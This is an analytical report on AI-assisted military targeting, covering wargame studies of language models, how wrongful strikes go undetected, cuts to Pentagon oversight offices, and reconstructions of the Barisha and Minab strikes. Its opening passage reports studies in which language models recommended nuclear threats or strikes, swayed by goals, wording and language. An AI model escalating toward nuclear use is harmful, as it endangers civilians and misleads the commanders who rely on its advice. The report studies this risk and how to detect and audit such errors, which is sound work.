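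Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in models' training texts. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. This explanation is compatible with one based on the model's goals, because a goal such as winning a dispute may lead a model to draw on the texts about threats.

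Even seemingly irrelevant changes to a prompt can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues tested nine models on one imaginary crisis, varying only the prompt's language. They report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios in thousands of variations, asking every question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Most of these were threats, and choosing at random would have given 40 per cent, since two of the five options were nuclear. The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone seeking advice, because a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent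 of the escalation questions. A staff officer who asks once may be advised to threaten force without learning that the next run would have advised against it.

People escalate too, and comparisons differ on whether AI models do so more. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than their models were. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which the human team kept escalating while the AI team played defensively. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate was the most common result.

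The experiments therefore show that small changes in wording, goals or deadlines can move a model from restraint to using nuclear weapons, but they do not show that language models are generally more warlike than people. An armed force would have to test its own system with its own prompts, and repeat the tests whenever either changed.

### Real crises

There appears to be no documented case of a real conflict that escalated because of automated weapons or AI advice. The best-known near miss happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would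 have done if Petrov had reported an attack, but Scharre points out that they would have had only minutes to decide and little reason to trust an American denial.

Several accidents described earlier are poor tests of the danger of escalation because they involved friendly forces or countries. The Patriot batteries hit British and American aircraft, and the drones that struck the Latvian fuel depot belonged to Ukraine, which Latvia supports. The Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner without starting a wider war, but its crew had misread a largely correct display.

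The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. Two nuclear powers with large autonomous forces have not yet faced each other in a serious crisis. In Ukraine, where both sides use such weapons, the war was already so intense that an extra exchange of fire would hardly stand out. Governments also have reasons to misreport the cause. One that wants to calm a crisis may blame a machine for a deliberate attack, while one that wants to look strong may claim that an accident was deliberate. Investigators would need both sides' logs to tell accidents from deliberate attacks.

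## Why errors are discovered late

Mistaken attacks on friendly forces usually come to light within hours because the victims have radios and commanders. When the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets, for example, someone on the radio told its crew to stop. A family in a van cannot contact the force that fired on it, and that force may record the strike as a success.

Detection lag is the time between an error taking effect and the responsible organisation recognising it. On 1 April 2018, for example, a US strike hit a vehicle near the Somali town of El Buur. US Africa Command announced the next day that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, according to the news site The Intercept (2019), the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. The lag was about a year, although the victims' relatives presumably knew much sooner.

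### How wrongful strikes accumulate

Suppose a model mistakes one kind of farm building for a barracks. It will keep doing so until someone notices, and the damage by then is roughly

wrongful strikes before discovery = strikes per day × error rate × days of lag

In a hypothetical example, a force that makes 1,000 strikes a day, gets 1 per cent of them wrong and takes 14 days to notice will have made 140 wrongful strikes by then. A force that makes 100 strikes a day will have made 28 in the same time, despite a higher error rate of 2 per cent. In either case, halving the time taken to notice would prevent as many wrongful strikes as halving the error rate.

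The formula assumes that discovering an error ends the problem. This is realistic for a faulty model, which engineers can withdraw, but less so for outdated database entries. Staff who discover that a clinic is wrongly listed as a militia office may still not know that a school in the next town is wrongly listed too.

The result also depends on how long the campaign lasts. Suppose two forces have the same list of 1,400 targets. The fast force finishes in a day and a half and makes 14 wrongful strikes, while the slow one takes two weeks and makes 28. If the error takes 14 days to discover, neither force finds it in time to prevent any of these strikes. If it takes one day, the slow force would have made only 2 wrongful strikes by then, but the fast one would already have made 10 of its 14. In a very fast campaign, even prompt discovery comes too late for most of the victims, so it is more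 important to find errors before the strikes begin.

### What tests before use can show

Larger tests can rule out smaller error rates. If a model gets a share p of cases wrong, the chance that it makes no mistake in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 3,000 cases, that chance is about 5 per cent. If a model passes 3,000 cases without an error, testers can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. If the model makes one mistake, testers need about 4,700 cases to reach the same conclusion, and if it makes two, about 6,300. Because of the base-rate problem, even an error rate below 0.1 per cent may be too high where real targets are rare.

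The rule also requires cases that are independent and represent the conditions in which soldiers will use the model. Three thousand frames from one drone flight show the same few vehicles, so they may count as only a few dozen independent cases. If 3,000 varied pictures include 60 taken in snow, a perfect score shows only that the error rate in snow is below about 5 per cent. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent in each of ten kinds of terrain and weather, testers would need 30,000 pictures. Strictly speaking, they would have to start again after every retraining, because a new version can make mistakes that the old one did not. In Ukraine, Maven's suppliers sometimes retrained their models overnight.

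Some errors would not appear however many pictures a model was tested on. CSIS's *Help Wanted*, an article by the defence analyst Carol Kuntz, gives the example of a model that recognises Russian tanks very accurately. If a member of the US coalition also uses Russian tanks, the model will identify them correctly and the army will attack its own ally. Someone who knows the operation has to notice that a Russian tank can no longer be assumed to be an enemy tank.

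In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a 2025 report for the same think tank, Kuntz traces AI errors to the training data, the algorithm or the user's interpretation of the result. She found that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing the tools it would need to predict how accurate its AI systems will be in the field. Individual programmes sometimes have excellent measures, but she saw no sign of department-wide ones that would help a soldier in the field or a commander deciding whether to authorise a system. Her wording is cautious, and there may be classified work that she could not discuss. She believes that the United States needs large networks of AI-guided sensors and weapons to deter China, but that it cannot responsibly rely on them until it can predict their mistakes.

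### Wrong results that look right

From the air, a strike that destroys the wrong house looks much like one that destroys the right house. The software draws the same yellow box around either house, so the error is harder to notice than a missile falling in an empty field.

The strike also destroys much of the evidence. An analyst with doubts could have watched the house for another day before the strike, but afterwards the people who lived there may be dead and their belongings burnt. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a target, the mistake is easier to correct because the target is still there.

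Patterns of error are hard to see from inside one unit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 teams each make 20 strikes a day, that 1 per cent of the strikes are wrong, and that staff hear about one wrongful strike in ten. Each team will hear of a case about once every 50 days and may well put it down to bad luck, while the force will hear of one every day. Someone reading all the reports could notice within a week or two that most of them involve the same kind of farm building, but only if the teams record cases in one place and in a comparable form.

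### Why the follow-up misses errors

After a strike, staff assess the damage, usually by comparing images from before and after. The images can show that a roof has collapsed, but not whether the people under it were fighters. Staff can therefore confirm that the weapon hit the chosen object much more easily than they can confirm that it was the right object. For example, if the database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, they will probably report that a barracks was destroyed.

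The military may also record the civilians it kills as enemies, as happened at El Buur. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command acknowledged only those two civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Some of these reports may have been false, but probably not all of them.

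The same problem affects a more recent Pentagon count, which acknowledged that US military operations killed 153 civilians in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The count excludes everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called the Pentagon's report "sickening" and a "joke". If a government treats everyone on a boat it attacks as an enemy, people killed in an attack on the wrong boat cannot appear in its count of civilian deaths.

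Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) shows that all 153 deaths in the official count come from three incidents in Yemen. Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the same campaign. The official count covers about two-thirds of those deaths but only a tenth of the incidents. Two of the three incidents it includes were very large, killing 80 and 68 people. A targeting system with a small but steady error rate would mostly produce small incidents, which are the ones missing from the count. Nothing in the published accounts connects the Yemen deaths to AI, and some may have been collateral damage rather than errors, but they are evidence of how much harm an armed force can overlook, whatever software it uses.

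Official inquiries may also miss the error if they only examine whether personnel acted properly on what they knew. In its investigation of the El Buur strike, which The Intercept (2023) published, the Pentagon acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. Such a finding helps decide whom to punish, but if the information was wrong and the procedures failed to catch it, the finding does not correct the cause.

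Secrecy delays discovery further. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is classified, Shabibi notes, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with others. In 2024, however, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of a set of American strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first such declaration about individual strikes. Up to three civilians reportedly died in the strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in a review released without publicity. The admission does not establish whether the software had picked a wrong target or the person was near a correct one.

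Reporters have exposed some errors that the military missed or concealed. The New York Times found that a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 had killed ten members of one Afghan family. American officials had said that the strike destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. The newspaper also uncovered a 2019 bombing in Syria that had killed dozens of civilians and been kept from the public by the military.

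### The Barisha strike

Nearly all these causes of delay played a part after the 2019 strike on a van near Barisha, Syria, in which two men died and a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost an arm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2019 | US aircraft fire on the van during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound |
| December 2019 | NPR reports Barakat's account that the men were farm workers on their way home |
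| June 2020 | A secret Pentagon assessment rejects the claim of civilian casualties |
| July 2023 | NPR reports on a redacted copy of the assessment, which it obtained by suing the Pentagon |
| 2026 | Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven reveals that Maven had detected the vehicle |

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the strike from that assessment. At 11.26 p.m. the van approached a junction where US forces had fought militants moments earlier, and turned towards the compound. American troops about 340 metres further up the road watched it drive 165 metres and did nothing to turn it back. An aircraft then fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, and another burst hit the van as it kept going. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on the unlit road.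 The assessment nevertheless treated the failure to stop as a sign of hostility.

Other evidence against the men weakened over time. A defence official had cited early reports that the van fired on the helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that no one had fired from the van. A pilot had judged from "secondary explosions" that the van was carrying weapons. The assessment later failed to establish what had exploded, and there is no indication that investigators visited the site. The military made a similar claim about an explosion after the Kabul strike and later admitted that the claim was wrong.

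The assessors questioned whether NPR's witnesses were truthful but apparently contacted none of them, including Barakat. An analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence showing that the men were combatants. In March 2023, Central Command found no record that anyone had written it. The Zomia Center, a group that represents victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike.

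None of this proves that Barakat's account is true. Central Command maintained that the allegations were "not credible", and the annex may be missing for an ordinary bureaucratic reason. But investigators who interview no survivors and visit no sites are very unlikely to discover any mistake. Ryan Goodman, a former legal adviser at the Pentagon, argued that the assessment considered whether the troops had acted reasonably with the information they had, but did not properly examine whether they had killed civilians by mistake.

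The software's part in the strike took longest to emerge. NPR's detailed 2023 account does not mention Maven. For more than six years, outside experts could discuss the warning shots and the pilot's judgement, but they did not know how the van had come to the commander's attention, so they could not ask whether Maven's flag had made it seem more suspicious than it was, or what else Maven had marked that night. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, saw the strike as one of many in which troops wrongly took civilians for a threat. That explanation does not involve AI, and it may be sufficient. The Barisha strike is much stronger evidence that an algorithm's role can stay hidden for years than that an algorithm caused a wrongful strike.

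### Mistakes that return as training data

An undiscovered error can also affect the next version of the software. Engineers need labelled pictures of targets to train it, and records of past strikes are useful because they are recent and come from the right theatre. But if staff recorded every hit as a success, training on those records would include pictures of wrongly struck objects labelled as real targets. It is not publicly known whether any armed force retrains its models on unverified strikes.

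Suppose a force has struck 1,000 vans and recorded them all as militia vehicles, but 20 were carrying farm workers, with ladders and crates on the roof. A model trained on these records will learn to flag similar vans as targets. Strikes on those vans add more records to the training data, and the share of farm vans among the examples may grow with each round.

As with other mistaken labels, tests based on the same records would not expose the problem. The old model, which flagged all 1,000 vans, scores 100 per cent. A better model that correctly leaves out the 20 farm vans scores 98 per cent, so the engineers may reject it as worse. Commanders would see a system that apparently never makes a mistake and would have little reason to check it.

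Engineers can break this loop by marking each strike as confirmed, wrong or unverified, and training only on the first two groups. They would have far fewer examples, and those might be unrepresentative, because a strike on a tank in the open is easier to confirm than one on a house in a besieged town. They would also have to keep records of the targets that analysts rejected, which the Israeli army reportedly threw away while building its Gospel targeting system.

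### Cuts to the offices that look for errors

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. Its internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives by February 2025. One action was to build a shared database in which all commands would record incidents in a standard form, which could have revealed patterns that no single unit can see. The database was due to start operating on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. The Army also stopped funding the instructors for red teams, which are groups of independent staff who challenge plans partly to prevent the mistaken identification of targets.

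The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which provides commands with expertise and analysis, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the attack on the school in Minab. The center has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Faster assessments would shorten the delay in discovering errors, but an assistant that read only the military's own files would repeat any errors in them.

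In May 2026 the commander in charge of the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the database the Army had stopped funding could have helped corroborate them.

Senior officers had opposed the cuts to the civilian protection programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) describes a poll from early 2025 in which Hegseth offered commanders three options for reducing it. Nine commanders chose the mildest, which would still have removed 65 per cent of the staff, and two rejected all three. Central Command asked to keep its full team of 16 and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Its argument was partly military, since a strike on the wrong object wastes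 a weapon and leaves the enemy unharmed. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

The problem of late discovery predates the cuts. The assessments of El Buur and Barisha date from before the programme existed, and the inspector general also criticised slow hiring and poor guidance before 2025. Whether the department is complying with the law is disputed. The inspector general wrote that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. Just Security reads the report as showing that the department is already breaking both the policy and the law, while the Joint Staff maintains that the commands still meet their legal duties.

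The Pentagon has also cut the staff who look for faults before weapons are used. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the cuts, according to War on the Rocks. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts.

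The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's remaining specialists reported that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO accepted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and the Pentagon argues that it will save money. The findings concern weapons in general and rely heavily on accounts from staff whose office had lost posts. They do not show that any AI system entered service with a fault that a larger office would have caught.

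Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that by the end of August 2026 the office had also taken all its public reports off its website. The Patriot case showed that a fault found in testing may still go unrepaired, but outside experts can press for a repair only if they know about the fault.

### Logs, audits and outside reports

A useful log would record, for each strike, which version of the model flagged the target, what score it gave, how old each piece of supporting information was, and what the reviewer opened before approving. After a wrongful strike, investigators could use the log to establish whether the software had played a part, which took more than six years at Barisha. If the strike was found to rely on a database entry that nobody had checked for eight years, staff could also search for every other target with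 an equally old entry and suspend those the same day. Without the log, they would have to find each of these targets separately, perhaps after striking it.

A log does not reveal by itself that a strike was wrong. For that, a force could audit a random sample of strikes, including those about which nobody has complained. The rule of three gives an idea of how many it needs. If 1 per cent of strikes are wrong, auditors must examine about 300 to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one wrongful strike. For a force that makes 1,000 strikes a day, the choice looks like this:

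| Audits per day | Days until 95% sure of finding a wrongful strike | Wrongful strikes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 30 |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every wrongful strike in the sample. If they recognise only half, each delay doubles. If they only reread the original target file, they will recognise hardly any, because the file contains the mistake. They need new evidence, such as later images, intercepted calls or testimony from people who lived nearby. Gathering it takes time and skilled staff, and auditors can rarely visit the site during a war.

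Outside groups already collect some of this evidence. Airwars had referred all three Yemen incidents that the Pentagon accepted for 2025, and its estimates were close to the official figures. For a strike on Ras Isa port, Airwars counted at least 84 civilian deaths and the Pentagon 80. For a strike in Sanaa, Airwars counted three or four and the Pentagon five. This agreement makes it harder to dismiss outside reports as propaganda, although the sample is favourable because it includes only three cases, all of which the Pentagon chose to accept. Both strikes took place in April 2025, but the Pentagon's figures did not become public until 16 months later.

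Outside reporting depends on people having phones and being able to speak freely, so it works less well where an armed group controls the area or the network is down. Monitors also cannot see the target file, so they may establish that a strike killed a family, but not whether the attacker aimed at the family's house by mistake or at a launcher next door. To find out, the armed force has to compare the report from the ground with its own log, and someone on its staff must have the time and authority to do so.

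## The Minab school strike, traced step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were arriving to take their children home. According to the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry, American officers had targeted the building because their data still listed it as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. It had been a school for about ten years. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

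Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. Airwars identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and Iranian officials reported at least 175 in March. Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites the highest total, a state media report of 168 children and 14 adults. Some of the difference may be due to a misunderstanding, because the Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, including adults. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because it is based on named victims.

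### What is established and what is not

Verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. The missile that hit the school probably did not go astray. Reuters found in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* that the school and at least six buildings in the adjacent compound were the only places struck within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March.

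Most of what the public knows about the targeting process comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They have given several news organisations much the same account, but nobody outside the government can check it against documents.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 2013 | The building is part of a naval base | Satellite images |
| 2013 to 2016 | Walls go up and the building gets its own entrances | Satellite images |
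| 2019 | An analyst records that the building is now a school | Unnamed officials |
| 2019 to 2026 | Reviewers keep the building on the target list | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Commanders override warnings about old intelligence | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Staff carry out formal target vetting, or skip it | Unknown |
| 28 February 2026 | A US missile hits the school | Video, satellite images, unnamed officials |
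| April 2026 | The investigator submits findings to Central Command | Members of Congress, an unnamed official |

### A correct entry that became wrong

The target entry was presumably correct when it was made. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

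The entry was out of date, an error that could occur without any recognition software. Each target in the database of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, has an identification number and an office responsible for keeping its information current. For the school, that office was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to one of the Washington Post's sources. Either could have caught the change by looking at a newer image. But the DIA had long given Iran's navy a low priority, concentrating on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. When President Trump made the navy a main target of the war, the base's importance rose much faster than the quality of the data about it.

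Entries in the database were easy to neglect. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry, reports that the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab entry was not unusual by that standard.

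### The analyst's note

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among staffs and agencies.

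This was a transmission error. The analyst had recognised the school, but the finding stayed in a system that the people developing targets apparently did not consult. The analyst or a supervisor could have asked the responsible office to correct the entry, and an automatic link would have made that request unnecessary. It is unclear whether the analyst's tool was among the sources that Maven draws on.

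It is also uncertain whether anyone read the note and dismissed it. In a 24 July letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and asked why they were ignored (Kaine (2026)). This wording implies that someone knew about them. But Kaine was relying on public reporting, so his letter is not independent evidence against the account that nobody saw the note.

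### Reviews and warnings

Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. They reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, but its age does not fully explain the mistake, because a picture from about 2019 should already have shown the walls, entrances and play area. The Washington Post found these features in Google Earth imagery from as early as 2017. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, offers the better explanation that reviewers had little reason to doubt that a building in a known military compound was military unless they compared pictures from different years.

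Computer-vision software can make that comparison pixel by pixel. But according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers commonly send a target to it only after they notice something odd. This practice does little to catch changes that reviewers overlook. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab.

Other software apparently did give a warning. Cohen reports that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of his sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If the report is right, this was an approval error, because the warnings reached people who could have ordered a new check or left the building off the first day's list. But a warning that intelligence is old is much weaker than a note that a building is a school.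 If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, commanders would have known that some of their targets were probably wrong, but not which ones.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September 2026 that US forces had directed the strikes at the school building while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. No published evidence suggests that a commander wanted to hit a school, so the deaths count as an unintended consequence. That does not excuse anyone who accepted the risk, just as it would not excuse someone who used a system with a known error rate.

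Formal target vetting might have exposed the old intelligence, but it is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Yet three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. A rule requiring vetting might have saved the children, but only if staff had skipped it. If they vetted the school and approved it as a target, the Pentagon would need to find out what evidence they consulted.

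Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that imagery and initial intelligence are only "the start" of the work on a target. Keeping the no-strike lists current was another possible safeguard, but Bryant said Hegseth's cuts to the center stopped its work on updating them. He said the lists were already widely known to be out of date while he worked there, so the cuts ended a possible fix for an existing problem.

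Usually a three-star commander approves such a target after lawyers have reviewed it. The public does not know who approved this one or exactly what they thought it was. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

### The morning of 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across Iran would close. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10.45. A father who survived said he had arrived at around 11.20 and was waiting outside the door when the first explosion came.

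By then, only a final check of the site could have prevented the attack. A satellite photographed the undamaged complex about 15 minutes before the time the governor gave for the strike, but there is no public evidence that anyone checked the target against an image from that day.

### What the military knew and what it published

Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. Two stages of damage assessment, which staff finished within a week, also indicated that American forces were responsible. The military therefore took no more than about a week after the strike to detect the mistake, but the entry had been wrong for about ten years before that.

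The public learned most of this from journalists. On 4 March, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) raised the possibility that the targeting information was outdated. On 7 March, Trump told reporters, without evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated the Tomahawk video. The New York Times reported the preliminary findings, including the outdated DIA data, on 11 March. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, gave the same cause, citing two sources briefed on the findings.

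A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and submitted findings in April. Central Command then held them, and a US official told Cohen that it needed to examine the matter further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress in July. That month Trump conceded it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake had led to the strike, but he doubted that a report could ever be conclusive. In October, according to DeCamp's summary of another Bloomberg report, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. There is no sign that the Pentagon had released it by early December. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the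 2021 drone strike in Kabul and gave details in less than a month.

Secrecy may also have kept the lessons from officers who were still choosing targets. Damage assessment normally has a third stage, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, study all available imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews. The US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but another of Cohen's sources disagreed.

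US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, when the role of outdated data became public. After 38 days of war they had hit more than 13,000, at least 7,500 of them after the military had good reason to suspect its older entries. Nobody has disclosed whether staff rechecked those entries before the later strikes.

### The argument over AI's role

The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested, located and ranked targets for the campaign, but no public evidence shows which of these it did for the school. People who disagree about AI's role at Minab are often answering different questions. Some ask whether a model mislabelled the school, others whether staff checked an old label less carefully because they trusted the software.

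An AI model almost certainly did not create the wrong label, since the entry was already wrong by 2016, before Project Maven existed. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the error, and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos for target lists. They add that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas staff had probably listed this compound long before the war.

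In September 2026, Bloomberg reported on the later checks, citing officials familiar with the unreleased inquiry. They described a "cascade of preventable failures" that included gaps in the data, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on Maven. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

Both accounts can be true. People may have made the entry and failed to correct it, and others may then have trusted software to catch the mistake. That would be automation bias, with staff taking the absence of a warning as reassurance. Bloomberg's officials were better placed to know on this point, because Albergotti's article appeared in March, before the investigator had submitted any findings. But officials who stress Maven's role may be drawing attention away from commanders who overrode warnings,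 and the full report could show that overreliance was a minor factor.

The reports of overridden warnings are hard to reconcile with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to flag problems. The warnings may have appeared in the databases but been lost when the target passed from one program to the next, so that Maven did not display them. Or commanders may have seen the warnings while more junior staff did not. Palantir's response is reasonable for the content of the entry, which belonged to the government, but it does not address whether Maven showed users how old the entry was.

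Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. An internet search would have found the school, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses. This is a good reason to have software search for such contradictions, but it has little bearing on the software used at Minab, since nobody appears to have given it that task. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Washington Post that feeding current and accurate data into a model is "your biggest challenge".

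### Without AI, in a slower campaign

The entry would have been just as wrong without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. As at Minab, an intelligence agency supplied a wrong target and the people who received it did not check it well enough.

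A slower campaign, however, would have given commanders less reason to override the warnings. It might also have saved most of the children even if nobody had found the error. CSIS's tenfold comparison implies that US forces without Maven could have hit about 100 targets in the first 24 hours instead of 1,000. If the Minab compound had not been among those 100, it would have been hit on a later day, when the schools were closed. But Iran's navy was a high priority, so the compound could still have been among them.

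The haste had another cause besides AI. Officials told Bloomberg that in the last days of February Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to compile targets. Without Maven, the same demand might have led to fewer strikes with equally hurried checks.

### With the same AI and linked databases

If the analyst's tool had been linked to the target database, the 2019 note would have appeared beside the entry that listed a military site. The error would have been easiest to correct there, because someone had already done the difficult work of recognising the school. Reviewers would also have had nearly seven years to act without the time pressure of a war.

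A link alone might not have prevented the strike. If someone did read the note and dismiss it, showing it to more people would have made it more likely, but not certain, that someone acted on it. Commanders who were willing to override warnings about old data might have overridden this one too, although a note containing the word "school" is harder to ignore. A stronger safeguard would automatically suspend a target whenever its entries in two databases conflict, until a named person resolves the discrepancy. An officer in a hurry could still resolve it wrongly, but investigators would know who had decided and on what evidence.

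Linked databases also share only what someone has noticed. The strikes on the compound also damaged a medical clinic. Satellite images show that the clinic was not walled off from the surrounding buildings until 2022, so a 2019 note about the school could not have included that change.

### With an automatic comparison against public maps

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for a system that automatically compares targets with services such as Google Maps and sends mismatches to a person for review. Minab would have been a good case for such a check, because the school had its own website and had been visible online for years. The check would not have depended on an analyst's note, as the link between databases did.

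The main drawback is false alarms, since many military bases have a mosque or a clinic on or near them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of 1,000 targets includes 10 that are really schools or clinics, and that public maps show 8 of these. Suppose the maps also show a civilian place at or near one in ten of the 990 real targets. The comparison would produce 107 alerts, 99 of them false. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 54 hours, or one eight-hour shift for seven analysts, which is little work for a list that staff can prepare weeks before a war.

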